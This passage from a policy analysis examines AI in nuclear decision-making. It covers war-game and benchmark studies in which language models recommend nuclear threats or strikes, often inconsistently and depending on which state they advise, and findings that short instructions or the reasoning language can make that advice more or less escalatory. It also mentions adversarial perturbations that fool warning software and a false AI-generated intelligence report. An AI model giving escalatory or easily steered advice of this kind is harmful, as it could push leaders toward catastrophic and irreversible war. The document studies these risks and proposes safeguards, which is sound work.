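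GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. With deadlines, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. If an AI adviser followed the same pattern, it might recommend patience to a leader who can wait but a nuclear strike to one who cannot. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may have contributed to the change along with the time pressure.

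The game also encouraged escalation. Territory shifted towards the side that escalated further, and a player who gained enough territory won outright. A model that used nuclear weapons under those rules may just have been playing well. Real leaders do not win by being more destructive than an opponent who can still retaliate. The game is therefore little evidence that restraint fails in real crises, which weakens one of the arguments for flexibility.

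In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected far more data using a simpler method. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the state being advised to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each one to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatened to use them far more often. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

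The models often contradicted themselves when asked the same question again. The table shows their answers to the escalation prompts.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
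| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Newer models have superseded at least the four American ones (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama). Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. This may partly reflect real doctrine. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But models could also be repeating an adversary's stereotype of a state, and the benchmark cannot distinguish this from advice based on the state's declared doctrine.

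The follow-up also let the models reject every option on the list. They did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, usually to combine options or attach conditions to one. A fixed menu can therefore exclude answers that a model would otherwise give, just as it can keep a leader from seeing other options.

Some of these tendencies are easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of an earlier war game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. A short instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Jensen and colleagues used a fairly random setting, so a less random one might also make their models more consistent.

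This is a fair reply to anyone who treats escalation as a fixed property of language models. But if an instruction of fewer than 50 words can make a model more peaceful, another could make it more aggressive, and whoever writes the instruction gains influence over the model's advice. The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Elbaum and Panter also measured only escalation, not whether the advice helped a state achieve its aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well.

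Simulations like these can show what kind of advice a model tends to give and how easily that advice changes, but not what a human leader would do with it. Computer Weekly points out that Payne's study did not test how people respond to AI, and the benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models'. A leader might follow the advice, ignore it or become more cautious after reading it. Finding out would require people to make decisions with and without AI in the same simulated crisis. The European Leadership Network (2026) has built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. It could be used for this comparison, although participants would still know that no lives were at stake.

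### One alarm under three doctrines

In a hypothetical case, a satellite reports four missile launches at three in the morning during a tense week. An AI program combines the report with intelligence that the enemy has moved its mobile launchers out of their bases, estimates a 70% chance that the launches are real, and displays "probably real". There are no missiles. The satellite detected reflected sunlight, and the enemy dispersed its launchers because it feared being attacked. The alarm reaches three leaders whose nuclear doctrines differ.

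| | Must fire before impact | Can ride out the attack | Has pre-delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The leader | The leader, or a successor if the attack is real | A field commander, if contact is lost |
| Information | The AI's assessment and perhaps radar | Radar, then explosions or their absence | The AI's assessment and a silent line |
| Time | About seven minutes | Hours or days | Ten minutes of silence, fixed in advance |
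| Worst likely result | Nuclear war by mistake | An alert that the enemy misreads | A nuclear strike the leader did not want |
| Who answers for the error | The leader, who had little chance to check | The leader, for the precautions taken | The leader and the commander, who can each blame the other |

The leader who must fire before impact has to compare two disasters. If B is the harm of losing the silo missiles in a real attack and C is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, firing makes sense only if the probability p that the attack is real satisfies

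p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken war would be ten times as bad as losing the missiles, launching is justified only when the probability that the attack is real is above about 91%. An estimate of 70% is well short of that, but the screen shows "probably", which could mean 55% or 95%. The person who chose that word did so long before the crisis and will not be on the call to explain it.

Radar could settle the matter if it reports in time. Suppose it would detect 95% of real attacks by then and almost never gives a false alarm. If it detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls to

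(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3) ≈ 10%

A leader who waits for the radar will probably not fire, but might fire if they decide a few minutes earlier or believe an adviser's suggestion that the enemy has jammed the radar. The leader would then be legally responsible for the war, having acted on an assessment they had no time to examine.

The leader who can ride out the attack sees the same words but can take precautions, such as ordering submarines to sea, and wait to see whether anything explodes. Even if the attack had been real, waiting would not have caused any more deaths in the cities, because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. The remaining danger is that the enemy sees the submarines leave and expects an attack. It is fair to hold the leader accountable for that precaution, because the leader had the time and means to choose a less visible one.

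The third leader made the main decision days earlier, authorising the commander of a short-range missile unit to fire if the warning system reports an attack and headquarters is silent for ten minutes. The alarm reaches both of them. While the leader is on the way to a shelter, the line fails for twelve minutes, and the leader can cancel the authority only over that line. The commander has to decide whether "probably real" counts as a report of an attack, which the order does not specify. If the commander fires, the leader can say that the order was meant for a confirmed attack, and the commander can say that both conditions were met. If the commander holds fire, nobody dies, but the commander may still have to explain why the unit disobeyed a standing order.

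## Turning pledges into procedures that others can check

In the hypothetical alarm, the outcome depended on details that governments do not publish, such as what "probably" means on a warning screen and when a standing order lets a commander fire. A rival learns almost nothing about these details from a promise of human control, so it may assume the worst. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that states would believe their adversaries had connected early warning to automatic launch, and might escalate as a result. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

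### What outsiders can and cannot see

Nuclear arms control has mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Software is harder to check than a missile silo, which takes months to build and shows up in satellite photographs, because an engineer can replace a program in minutes without changing anything outside the building. Inspectors could record a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it on their next visit. But a match would only prove that the file was the same on the computer they inspected, and the command system could be running on a different one.

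The number of systems also makes checking harder. The federation counts more than 200 programmes in the American NC3 network. If one of 200 broke a rule and inspectors examined ten at random, they would have a 5% chance of picking it.

Inspectors would then have to work out what the program does. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that methods for testing and validating military AI were at a very early stage. They also described how changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a program misclassify it. An inspector who took home a copy of a warning program could search for changes that make a missile look like clutter, so even a state that keeps its pledge has a good reason to refuse inspection.

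Outsiders can see much more of a country's nuclear forces than of the software those forces use. Satellites photograph silos, radars, air bases and the garrisons of mobile launchers. Contracts, laws and testimony also reveal some of the software, at least in democracies. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was describing the analysis of large data streams, so the statement is not evidence that AI advises on nuclear use.

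Outsiders cannot see what appears on a leader's screen, what confidence level a program must reach before it reports an attack, or whether an officer checked the data before pressing a key. They also cannot see sealed orders or pre-delegated authority. Other governments can therefore estimate whether a state could safely wait, but not whether a person would really be in control.

### Fail-safe reviews

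A state can check its own systems without showing them to anyone else by carrying out a fail-safe review, an independent and regular examination of everything that could lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The main advocate of these reviews is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. The US Congress required one in the defence act for fiscal 2022. According to NTI, the act required the defence secretary to set up an independent advisory committee, and the aims included protection against false warnings. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

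AI makes these reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave as designed or that tests can validate them. It adds that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise and would have to examine intelligence and targeting software as well as nuclear command. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, likewise expects the most serious risks to come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, rather than AI with authority over the weapons.

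Reviewers also need a standard to judge by. In February 2025, participants in the federation's workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. Su and colleagues recommend that future reviews cover AI model failures, and that nuclear-armed states that already cooperate develop common ways to assess the risk. They also report that when the British Ministry of Defence was asked in Parliament about AI in nuclear command, it said that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way.

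A fail-safe review is the easiest measure to accept because foreigners don't see the results, but that secrecy also means it does little to reassure them. They can learn that a review took place, who led it and whether the legislature received a report. A government could also publish the reviewers' questions without the answers. An independent review is harder to conduct in a dictatorship. A North Korean committee that found the clause on automatic strikes dangerous would be criticising a law that Kim Jong Un wanted.

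### A warning source without AI

Officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. A state could preserve this kind of check by keeping at least one source of warning free of machine learning. No government is known to have proposed this as an international rule.

Some automation would have to remain, because nobody can read unfiltered radar echoes by eye. The separate source would need traceable, rule-based software, its own display and its own communication link to the officers who assess an attack. Those officers would have to practise using it, because people lose skills when machines do the work for them.

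Even a small overlap between two sources does great damage. In the earlier example, two independent sensors that each raised a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 made a joint alarm about 91% likely to be real. Suppose that a shared AI model causes one in ten of each sensor's false alarms, and that it always misleads both together. A joint false alarm then happens on about 1 day in 10,000, and the probability that a joint alarm is real falls to

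0.0000098 ÷ (0.0000098 + 0.0001008) ≈ 9%

A separate early-warning channel without AI would cost the United States and Russia least, because both already have warning satellites and radars, but it would be expensive for a state with few sensors. Congress wants AI in early warning, and this rule would allow it in every other channel. Foreign governments could confirm that a second set of sensors exists, but not that its data reach the leader unprocessed.

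### Bans on AI at named stages

Most proposed bans concern the launch decision. Hruby and Miller advised states to avoid automated retaliation and supported a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology was better understood. The federation's report recommends keeping AI out of launch authority. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think none is in operation yet, so states would have nothing to dismantle.

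The same study warns that states could evade such a ban by classifying a weapon as conventional, so it considers extending the ban to every platform that can carry either kind of warhead. States would be far less likely to accept this broader ban. The United States would have to limit autonomy in aircraft and cruise missiles that it wants mainly for conventional war, and China might have to do the same with its DF-26 missile. Russia could object because of Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone it is reportedly developing. The head of Russia's missile forces has called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", which leaves room for Russia to change its position later.

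A second type of ban would cover attacks on nuclear command systems. According to The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants China and the United States to forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems. Neither government has endorsed these proposals. A country might detect such an attack but not be able to tell whether a person had ordered it.

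A ban on AI in early warning would cover the stage where states are most likely to use it, but it would first have to distinguish AI from the automation that early-warning systems have used since the Cold War. The United States would certainly resist, since section 1638 encourages this use.

### Minimum decision times

A rule could also require leaders to wait a set time between receiving a warning and ordering a launch. No government is known to have proposed a specific number of minutes. The federation's workshop came closest to such a proposal, observing that changes in doctrine can give leaders more time to decide with less risk than AI. Its report recommends comparing the two before adding AI to nuclear command.

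Blair's timetable shows why a state that plans to launch under attack would object to a minimum deliberation time. The president starts to deliberate ten minutes after the enemy launch, and the first missile leaves five minutes after deliberation ends. If a rule required 15 minutes of deliberation, that missile would leave at minute 30, when enemy warheads have already begun to land. A seven-minute minimum would still allow launch under attack but would give the president no more time than now.

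Britain would lose almost nothing by accepting a minimum delay of several hours, because its submarines are officially at several days' notice to fire. India would also lose almost nothing, provided that its leaders' successors and its communications survived. Pakistan could not accept the delay as easily, even though it does not plan to launch on warning, because Indian troops might overrun its short-range weapons in those hours.

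Other states could see a physical delay before a launch, but they could not time a leader's deliberation. If crews piled earth on the doors of missile silos, satellites could photograph the mounds, and clearing them would take hours. Storing warheads away from missiles has a similar effect. In a crisis, however, each side might see the other clearing its silos and hurry to clear its own first.

### Exchanging definitions and doctrine statements

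The five NPT nuclear-weapon states already have a forum for this, the P5 process. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026 to better understand one another's doctrines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). None of the five has publicly described the talks. France chairs the process, and its foreign minister had listed reducing strategic risks among the year's subjects. That could include AI, though the list did not mention it.

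Even careful readers disagree about what the existing promises cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders' statement covered only the decision to use those weapons. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

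A useful statement would name, for each stage from warning to launch, who has to act, what original data that person can see and whether they may refuse. Outsiders could then check it for contradictions against leaked documents or contractors' advertisements, which is almost impossible when a state promises only "human control". The statement would still not prove that anyone follows the procedure.

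Resolution 80/23 calls for published doctrines of this kind, but none of the nuclear-armed states voted for it. Britain, France and the United States could explain privately to Russia and China what they mean by "critical", but Russia objects to common definitions and China to uniform standards of transparency. Talks among these five states would also leave out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Su and colleagues suggest national declarations instead, perhaps reinforced by the UN Security Council.

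### Notifying others of incidents

An AI program that broke into a nuclear command network by accident would look like the start of an attack. If the government responsible quickly admitted the accident, it might prevent retaliation. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the wider dialogue had begun and the channel was being established (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

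In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for such a channel to work, both governments would need to make AI companies report serious incidents, agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff. Sisson adds that an incident involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) observes that no one can force a government to report. It also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A government might never report an error like that, because it is internal and embarrassing.

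A message reporting an accident can be a lie. Suppose that accident and attack seem equally likely, and that a government would report every accident but disguise half of its attacks as accidents. The message then raises the probability of an accident from 50% to only 67%. It becomes more convincing if the sender also stops the program or provides technical data that the victim can compare with its own.

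The burden is small under any doctrine, but neighbours with short missile flight times between them have the most to gain, and Su and colleagues single out India and Pakistan. Resistance comes mainly from distrust. The Los Angeles Times reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks they naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

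### Bilateral and treaty commitments

Some agreements are easier to check because they regulate behaviour that the other side can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. Su and colleagues propose similar rules for AI-enabled systems, including at sea, where underwater drones might follow missile submarines. A submarine's crew may notice a drone, but it cannot detect a program analysing sonar recordings in a distant office.

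Other states can also check advance notices of missile tests, since their sensors will show whether a launch matches the announcement. Russia has notification agreements with China and the United States, but those two have none with each other. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) reports that China still notified the United States before two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

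On 18 November 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* urged the three leaders to commit to meaningful human control and to regular fail-safe reviews. When they met in Shenzhen the next day, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The nuclear passages that the European Council on Foreign Relations quotes from their declaration contain neither commitment.

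A binding treaty is much less likely. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026. In October, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, argued that the verification system of the nuclear test-ban treaty could not establish whether states had stopped all explosions. A government that considers this system inadequate is unlikely to trust a ban on certain software, which leaves no trace like the ground shaking from an explosion.

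Some states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They worry that a rule requiring humans to decide on nuclear use might legitimise that use. Su and colleagues report that this concern led the United States to drop a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

### Which measures suit which doctrine

| Measure | What outsiders could check | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
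|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | That it happened and who led it | States with independent reviewers | Dictatorships |
| Warning source without AI | That separate sensors exist | States with several kinds of sensor | States with few sensors |
| Ban on AI launch decisions | Very little | States that clearly promise human control over the decision | States that gain from suspicions of automation |
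| Ban on AI in warning | Very little | States that ride out an attack | States that launch under attack |
| Minimum decision time | Physical delays | States with missiles at sea | States that launch under attack, and Pakistan |
| Detailed doctrine statement | Later contradictions | Large forces | Small forces that rely on concealment |
| Incident notification | Incidents that the other side detects | All | States that use secret cyber operations |

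Openness is riskier for a small force because each secret protects a larger share of it. If a disclosure helped an enemy find ten mobile launchers, that would expose 5% of a force of 200 but half of a force of 20. Revealing one communication route does limited harm to the United States, which sends a launch order by several, but a poorer state may have only one that works.

A state that can wait until after a first strike to retaliate has little need to decide quickly, but it may depend on secrecy to survive that strike. China and India could therefore offer long delays more easily than detailed descriptions of their command systems. The United States could describe its procedures more freely, but would resist any delay that ruled out launching under attack. A package that required both from every state would give all three a reason to refuse.

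### Would no first use do more than a rule on AI?

China wants the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to adopt no first use, and India offered again in 2026 to help turn its own no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. Such an agreement could affect human control even if it did not mention AI.

Even if a rule on AI cut false alarms tenfold, a leader who launches on warning would still face ten false alarms for each real attack in the earlier example. A leader who waits for nuclear explosions would not launch in response to any of those false alarms. No first use would also remove the need to judge whether a conventional defeat justifies using nuclear weapons. That judgment depends on ordinary military intelligence, where AI is already in use.

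However, the first of these benefits comes from waiting, which a no-first-use pledge does not require. China could fire on warning and believe that it was keeping its pledge. Britain has made no such pledge but can wait for days before firing. A no-first-use pledge would also permit a machine to retaliate automatically after the first nuclear explosion, whereas a ban on AI launch decisions would not.

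The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics consider China's proposal unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. A missile that can retaliate can also strike first, so no inspection could prove the pledge sincere. American officials also fear that allies would lose confidence in US protection.

Promises about AI are as open as no-first-use pledges to the objection that they cannot be verified. A no-first-use pledge is easier to check if the state arranges its forces to match, for instance by storing warheads separately or keeping few missiles in vulnerable silos. Other governments could see some of these arrangements and might notice if the state reversed them in a crisis, but they would have no such warning of a change to its software. A no-first-use agreement without changes to forces would probably do less for human control than a good fail-safe review, but an agreement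 that included them would do more than any rule on AI to give leaders time to decide.

States could also promise not to launch on warning, which would secure the extra time without settling the dispute over first use. The Pentagon already says it does not rely on launching under attack, so the United States would give up an option it thinks it is unlikely to need. But it would also lose the uncertainty the option creates for an attacker, which was the main reason Chambers and colleagues gave for keeping the option.
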